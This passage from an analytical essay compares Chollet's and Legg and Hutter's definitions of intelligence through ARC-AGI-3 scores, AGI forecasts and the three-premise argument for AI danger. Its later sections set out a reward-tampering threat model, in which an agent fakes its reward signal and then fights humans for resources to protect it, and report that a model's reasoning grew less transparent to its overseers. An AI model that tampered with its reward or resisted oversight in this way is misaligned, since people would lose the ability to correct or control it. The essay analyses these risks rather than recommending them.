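Astra learned the private games in any ordinary sense of the word. They were unlike the public ones, and it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them, so it apparently did not succeed by trying everything. By contrast, the winners of a 2025 preview contest explored as many actions as possible, hoping to stumble on a solution, and the best of them scored 12.58%.

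The measure's weak point is that the foundation counts only moves in the game as actions. It leaves out reasoning steps, tool calls and everything the model absorbed in training. *ARC-AGI-3* presents the action count as a single measure covering data, time, computation and risk. This is plausible for data and risk, because every move reveals something and may lose the player a life, but it does not work for computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game, while the foundation paid human testers the equivalent of roughly $13 to $21 a game.

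Pretraining is the more serious omission. In his 2019 paper, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with sufficiently similar priors, a condition hardly met by a person and a model trained on a large part of the internet. The action count cannot make up for this omission, because a learner can finish in few moves by being either efficient or well prepared. Under the formula, a learner like system A in the worked example, which starts with 80% of the solution, would finish in few moves but score at most 0.2.

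A defender could reply that human testers are adults who have spent years on puzzles and video games, and nobody subtracts that experience either. The designers also tried to make preparation useless by excluding letters, numerals, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and by avoiding resemblance to existing games. This is a fair reply, and these precautions probably rule out the idea that Astra simply remembered solutions. They do not rule out training on large numbers of generated lookalike games, a danger the foundation itself describes. The scores show that a machine can master unfamiliar small games in as few moves as people need, but not that it can do so from as little prior knowledge, a comparison central to Chollet's definition.

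It is also unclear what else the scores predict. In 2019 Chollet wanted statistical evidence that success on a test goes with success on real tasks, and he admitted that ARC had none. GPT-5.6 Sol fits poorly with such a link, since it solved a famous conjecture while scoring 7.8%. Later results fit better. According to Faisal, the foundation links high ARC-AGI-3 scores to two later mathematical proofs, one of the Riemann hypothesis and one concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, and thinks they all draw on the same abilities, such as planning, memory and exploration. The timing is consistent with this, but a few striking cases fall far short of the statistical evidence Chollet wanted.

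The foundation also does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. Its definition covers any skill that a human can acquire, and no collection of grid games could show that a system can acquire them all. Each ARC test is designed around something that people still do better than AI. The next, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in early 2027 and will focus on inventing new ideas. A low score can therefore be an objection to a claim of AGI, and a high score only removes that objection. Anyone who accepts the definition could declare AGI achieved only after test designers could no longer find tasks that people do better.

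### Systems that use very little data

Some much weaker systems come closer to what Chollet wanted to reward. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC's own puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize gave awards to two similar efforts, the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC. The Tiny Recursive Model, with about 7 million parameters, reached roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has no pretraining. It trains only on the puzzle it is solving, searching for the shortest description of the grids, and solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

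A program can solve some ARC puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that searches for short rules and scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 a task. Combined with the previous year's winning network, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Despite its low cost, the program relies on priors, because Case and Danger wrote core knowledge into it by hand.

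The test scores cannot settle whether Chollet's formula would rank any of these systems above the 91.25% winner, because the ranking depends on the formula's ratio, which the test does not measure. CompressARC is the clearest case. With value and skill set to 1 and the ratio's ceiling near 1, solving 4% of the tasks earns it at most about 0.04. The winner would score below that only if its average ratio on the tasks it solved were under about 0.044, which would happen if, for instance, its training had already supplied 96% of every solution. That is conceivable for a system trained on enough synthetic puzzles, but nobody has a way to check.

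### The same scores on Legg and Hutter's scale

Legg and Hutter do not need such a number. Pretraining does not count against an agent on their scale, and a model with an adapter and the same model without one are two agents with separate scores. ARC-AGI-3 has the form of their theory, with actions, observations and a signal of success. But they would question the choice of games, because Υ covers all computable environments and gives more weight to simple ones, whereas the foundation chose 135 games and weights them equally within each set.

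Even perfect play in all 135 games would directly add almost nothing to an agent's Υ. If the shortest program for each game were 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) long, each game's weight would be only 2^−8000. ARC scores could still be indirect evidence of Υ if agents that learn these games quickly also tend to do well in the simpler environments that carry most of the weight. But the sample favours human strengths, because when fewer than two of its ten testers could finish a game, the foundation sent it back to its developer for changes. For ranking agents of any kind, some of those games might have been more informative before the changes.

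## What each definition implies for AGI forecasts and for arguments about danger

AGI forecasts differ by decades partly because forecasters have different events in mind. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) reports that the company defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In spring 2026, the median expert on a large forecasting panel gave 2050 as the likely year for AGI.

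The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts for a much harder milestone. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The median expert put the chance of this before 2100 at 80%, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 80% and 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and an even chance some time later in the 2050s. A footnote in the same post describes the milestone as beating top human performance on most non-physical work, which is a different event.

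FutureSearch had the same problem when it compared individual forecasters over time. It used one definition for all of them, the automation of most purely cognitive labour at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. It admitted that this was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

These milestones all concern performance, regardless of how much data a system needed to reach it. The panel's cost limit covers only running the system, so a developer could spend any amount on training. The panel also judges systems against professionals' performance in 2025, which gives developers a fixed target to prepare for. A system that had learned every 2025 occupation from enormous amounts of data might qualify even if it took far longer than a person to learn a new one. Such a system would not meet the ARC Prize Foundation's definition, which requires AGI to acquire any human skill as efficiently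 as a human.

### Legg's forecast and his change of definition

Legg's forecast has hardly changed in fifteen years. In a 2011 blog post he gave human-level AGI a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, which implies an even chance by about 2027. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He said he had formed this view around 2001, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. That growth would reward people for finding algorithms that could use both, and better algorithms would in turn attract more investment. Legg calculated that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to eventually lead to AGI.

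Under Chollet's formula, experience beyond a human lifetime's worth lowers a system's score to the extent that it is relevant and new. Legg's prediction could therefore come true on schedule through a method that brings machines no closer to human efficiency. But Legg did not think data alone would be enough. He told Patel that language models lacked episodic memory, which lets people learn specific facts very quickly, and that the fix would probably be a change of architecture.

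Legg's idea of the goal has changed more than his forecast dates. In the same interview, he called the reference machine "a free parameter" in universal intelligence and an unresolved part of the problem. He now thinks the natural choice is to emphasise environments like the ones people live in, because human intelligence is familiar, known to be possible and economically important. This is very close to Chollet's conclusion, though Legg reached it by considering the weakness in his own formula.

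Υ is a weighted sum, so a high reward in one environment can offset failure in another. Legg's later standard, "minimal AGI", also drops this allowance, because a system has to handle all the cognitive tasks that people typically perform. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he proposes a broad set of tests, followed by months in which teams with full access to the system search for anything it cannot do. Since people typically learn new tasks, this search should expose a slow learner, as well as a fast learner that has not yet learned much.

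| Milestone | Vast knowledge, slow to learn | Fast to learn, little knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's definition | could pass | fails |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | could pass | fails |
| Legg's minimal AGI | fails | fails |
| ARC Prize's definition | fails | could pass |

Legg expects full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he kept to his 50% estimate for 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said AGI was here. Legg disagreed, and thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's own definition.

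Chollet's public statements about progress have changed more. In 2017 he wrote of superhuman AIs "developed collectively over centuries". By 2025 he was discussing what it meant that machines had passed his first test, ARC-AGI-1. In a post reproduced on Willison's weblog, Chollet called it the most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible and wrote that failing it meant a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. Machines that pass it have therefore overcome the limitation he had long considered most important, but only on a test he regards as elementary.

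### The mathematical proofs of 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the same forecasting panel in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize for each. It happened in 2026, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and a result about the forced Navier–Stokes equations. The experts evidently expected slower progress, although an early solution does not refute a 60% forecast.

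The experts also seem to have underestimated progress in software. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long the tasks take humans. The median expert in the spring 2026 survey predicted that this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. These two cases are a reason to expect the panel's milestone before 2050, although neither is direct evidence about the milestone's hardest requirement, which is to cover every occupation.

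The proofs fit awkwardly into Legg's sequence because they resemble the exceptional achievements he reserves for full AGI, yet in September he was still waiting for minimal AGI. Under his and Hutter's original definition, the proofs count as reward regardless of how much mathematics the models had read. A program that states a theorem and checks proofs of it can be short even if the theorem is extremely hard, so Υ gives such an environment more weight than its difficulty would suggest.

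On Chollet's view, the proofs are good evidence that a model can handle novel problems, since nobody had written down a solution it could memorise. But they are poor evidence of efficiency because, as Patel pointed out to Legg, language models train on trillions of tokens (fragments of text), far more than anyone reads in a lifetime.

Chollet's formula gives a strange result in mathematics, where the difficulty lies in searching for a proof. The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, which counts bits and ignores computing time. A short program could go through all possible texts in order of length and stop at the first one that a proof checker accepts. It would eventually succeed for any provable theorem, so the shortest solution is never much longer than the checker plus the statement of the theorem. A model that already encodes the rules of proof starts with nearly all of those bits, so its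 priors are close to 1 and the generalisation difficulty is close to 0. The formula would therefore give almost no credit to the model, or to a human mathematician, for proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### An argument for danger in three premises

A common argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic has three premises: that machines can far exceed people in intelligence, that greater intelligence brings greater power to achieve goals, and that the machines' goals may conflict with ours. Many versions add an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which then does the same. Thorstad lists the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom among its defenders, along with Ray Solomonoff, one of the inventors of the complexity measure that both definitions use.

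Chollet attacked the first premise in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists, writing that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. Yudkowsky granted that no method works everywhere, but ranked methods by the range of patterns they can learn. A rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73% suits only a coin that lands heads that often. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance from the flips so far, does about as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can go further and notice that a sequence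 keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only estimate a one-third chance of heads. People can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot because human learning is general in this sense. Yudkowsky is right, and his ranking depends only on the kinds of environment found in the real world. Chollet's 2019 paper likewise treats generality as a matter of degree.

Chollet also argued that a brain can do little without a suitable body and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language. Yudkowsky replied that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot. He cited DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch by playing itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. The example is less general than he suggests, because the rules of Go let a computer generate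 unlimited experience, whereas an AI that studies a disease has to wait for experiments. Mathematics is more like Go, since software can check a formal proof immediately, and this may be one reason AI advanced so fast there.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems nobody else could and take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains all share one design and differ little in size, so we can learn almost nothing from the differences between them about what another design could do. No chimpanzee has built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that humans could not. Yudkowsky's answer seems to refute Chollet's inference.

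Chollet's best argument was that a single AI could no more design its successor than a single person could, because creating AI takes a whole civilisation, with billions of brains and the accumulated help of books, computers and science. Yudkowsky countered with the game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under four chess masters. He argued that speech is slow and people combine their efforts badly, while a machine could connect its parts much more closely. The game shows that numbers are a poor guide to ability, but it does not show that one mind can do without a civilisation, because Kasparov had himself learned from generations of other players.

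Chollet maintained that self-improving systems already exist and run into bottlenecks. Science, for example, builds on its own results, yet by his account it advances at a roughly linear pace. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about the pace of recent science, which he blamed on bureaucracy, but pointed out that world GDP has grown exponentially. GDP growth does refute the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially. But an economy is an entire civilisation, so its growth also fits Chollet's picture of how improvement happens. Yudkowsky accepted that physical limits would eventually stop growth, but called it a fallacy to infer safety from a limit, since a supernova's heat is also finite and still dangerous.

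The exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky does not settle how fast any intelligence explosion would be. In his 2019 paper, Chollet is closer than he was in his essay to Yudkowsky's view that machines could surpass people. He sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper bound, and writes that systems with greater generalisation power or a broader scope "would feature intelligence beyond that of humans".

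### What a ceiling on efficiency would limit

Chollet later offered another reason to doubt that machines could be vastly more intelligent than people. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder, which brings only marginal improvement once the ball is nearly spherical. By Towell's account, Chollet believes that people are already close to the optimum and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed, memory and recall by using tools.

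The 2019 formula has such a ceiling, at a ratio of about 1, but that does not show that people are near it. Towell accepts that they are, at least for learning from few examples, and cites a human score of about 85% on ARC from a time when machines scored lower. Machines have since caught up, though their training makes it unclear how efficiently they learn.

Towell uses Chollet's own point about specialisation against him, arguing that human minds are nearly optimal only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. He adds that a notebook can store 500 variables but does not let anyone consider them all together. He cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which succeeded where decades of human work with computers had not. He concludes that people could build systems they cannot control because they cannot follow the systems' reasoning. AlphaFold only partly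 supports his point about the limits of tools, because it is itself a tool that people built and use. But the worry about control does not depend on how efficiently the system learns.

Even if people were near the ceiling on learning efficiency, machines could still be far more capable. Suppose people turn information into skill at 80% of the best possible rate. A perfect machine would be only 25% more efficient. If it also took in information a thousand times faster, it would gain skill 1,250 times as fast as a person, and thousands of copies could study different subjects and share what they learned. Bottlenecks would reduce this advantage. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress only fiftyfold. A similar twentyfold loss would still leave the machine learning about 60 times as fast as a person. Chollet's formula also multiplies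 the ratio by skill, which the ceiling doesn't limit.

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Nobody could enforce such a limit in units of Legg and Hutter's Υ, because no program can compute it. A limit on Chollet's ratio would not serve the purpose, because a system could stay within it and keep gaining speed, knowledge and copies. The companies would have to limit what systems can do or the computing power behind them.

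### From intelligence to power

The second premise is almost true by definition for Legg and Hutter, who equate intelligence with the ability to achieve goals. But a higher Υ does not guarantee power on Earth, because an agent could raise its Υ by doing better in many other environments while getting worse in ours. The argument therefore also depends on general ability carrying over to our world, which is plausible for an agent that has had time to learn about it.

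Under Chollet's definition the premise needs more support, because an efficient learner with no data, tools or resources has little power. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), which examines Bostrom's case for existential risk, similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the ability to solve problems using technology. It notes that human intelligence has not changed much, so the growth of human power must have come largely from other sources. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet offers an answer, which is that a machine could read the internet, use the same tools as people and connect to them more directly than people can. Whether it could do these things in practice depends on what its developers allow.

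Under Chollet's definition, a system can also be dangerous without being very intelligent. In his scheme, it is the finished skill program that acts, and he regards that program as unintelligent. A model that owed almost all its ability to training could score very low and still be extremely good at breaking into computers. Evidence that a model learns inefficiently is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

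A definition based on efficiency can equally support arguments for concern. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He measured optimisation by the share of possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieves. A smaller share means stronger optimisation, and a share of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. Intelligence is optimisation power across many domains, relative to the resources used. Like Chollet, he gives less credit for success that takes more resources, but he also makes the agent's preferences part of the definition, which Chollet does not. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a more intelligent agent with the same resources is better at getting what it wants.

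### Where the goals come from

Legg and Hutter noted that when a test uses rewards instead of instructions, a low score may mean that the subject cannot do the task, or only that it has not worked out what the task is. Uncertainty about what the rewards mean could become dangerous in an agent much cleverer than its trainers.

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne make this case in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that reward depends on the number on the box, and that it depends on what the camera sees. A capable agent would have reason to test which is right, and could do so by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Once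 that worked, it would have reason to protect the arrangement from interference. More energy and resources could always make the arrangement slightly safer, so people would be competing with the agent for them.

The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong initial bias towards the harmless hypothesis and can test the two hypotheses without giving up much reward. It also assumes that there is some way to take control of the reward and that the agent would defeat weaker opponents who tried to stop it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne name designs to which the conclusion might not apply, including agents that imitate people and agents that plan only over short periods.

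In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner challenges the starting point by arguing that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not produce a system whose goal is reward. The objection has little force against AIXI, which maximises expected reward by construction, but much more against trained neural networks, whose goals nobody specifies directly. Even if Turner is right about those networks, their goals would then be unknown, so the objection does not refute the third premise.

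Chollet says little about any of this. He assumes that the system aims to produce skilled programs but does not "attempt to model why" it should. When he mentions risk, he means the danger a learner faces while gathering experience. His definition is compatible with a machine that does only what people ask and with one that resists them, so any argument for or against danger needs separate assumptions about the machine's goals.

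Legg helped to put reward at the centre of a definition of intelligence, but he does not rely on it to make AI safe. He told Patel that reinforcement "does have some dangerous aspects", and that trying to contain a very capable system probably won't work. Instead he wants AI to reason explicitly about the likely results of each option and judge them by ethical principles that society has chosen, while people check the reasoning. Patel objected that a system can understand an ethical theory without following it, and Legg again proposed checking the system's reasoning.

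That answer depends on people being able to read the reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, when DeepMind launched an institute with Legg among its leaders, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of DeepMind warned that Astra's reasoning had become less transparent. They thought that competition might weaken companies' incentive to fix this and that regulation could help. Legg told the Financial Times that capabilities must not advance faster than safety, and that slowing the release of frontier models was worth considering.
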